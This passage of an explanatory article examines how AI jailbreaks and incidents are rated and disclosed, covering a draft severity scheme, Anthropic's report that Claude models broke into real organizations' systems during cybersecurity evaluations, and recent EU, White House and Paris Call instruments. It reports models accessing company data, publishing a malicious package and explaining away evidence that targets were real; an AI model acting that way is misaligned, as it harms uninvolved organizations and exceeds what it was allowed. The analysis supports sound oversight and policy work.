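| Ease of finding the technique | It takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain rates 0, whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would presumably have rated 0. A company facing a shutdown has an obvious interest in such a rule, though it also reflects the sensible idea of marginal risk. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but today it would rate 0 because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

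Like Kapoor and colleagues' method, the draft can miss risks that build up through many small additions. It also gives more weight to output that helps experts than to output that helps only novices. This weighting suits attacks that few people could otherwise carry out, but it could underrate a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners attack poorly defended companies.

The developer still assigns the rating. The draft lets it raise a rating above the calculated score but not lower it. This limits one kind of abuse, but the developer could still score the individual factors too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert and publishing how often companies overrule the expert.

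### When the laboratory finds its own failure

Some weaknesses are discovered because a model does harm without being jailbroken. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

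The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. The models ran without the usual safeguards because the tests were supposed to measure their full ability.

Claude Opus 4.7 broke into one company's systems in four runs and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization but stopped after identifying the target as real.

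Anthropic identified the three cases on July 24, told Irregular and tried to contact the affected organizations on July 27, and published its report on July 30. This was quick for software disclosure, but the earliest case dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins. Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to disclose, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that part.

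In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Staff found it while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR, so the prospect of an outside review improved the disclosure before the review took place. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away good evidence that the targets were real. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not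 have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

That correction matters to other developers because an operational failure would mainly concern laboratories with a similar test setup, while recklessness in the model could cause trouble anywhere it works with few safeguards. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

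The UK's AISI reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 on August 4. The model was deliberately given internet access in that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic now plans to publish regular accounts of its models' behavior, with criteria for what it reports and when. These accounts are voluntary, and a company that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose. Even so, the July case shows that one company's openness can help others. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and without that review the affected organizations might never have learned of the break-ins.

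### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act is the only one of three recent instruments with legal force. It entered into force in 2024 and requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm would normally fall outside this definition. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether stolen login details and a few hundred rows of data amount to serious harm.

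OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor might ask how a company handles jailbreak reports, but an audit doesn't give outside researchers a place to send them. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

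The Paris Call of November 9 comes closest to the idea of alerting everyone affected, because its signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The signers include six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The French group CeSIA says the agreement lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines for the alerts.

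The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among those attackers already use. A signer that finds a jailbreak that also works on those models has no channel under the agreement for telling their makers. Like the AI Act, the promise concerns incidents, so companies may share an alert only after someone has used the weakness.
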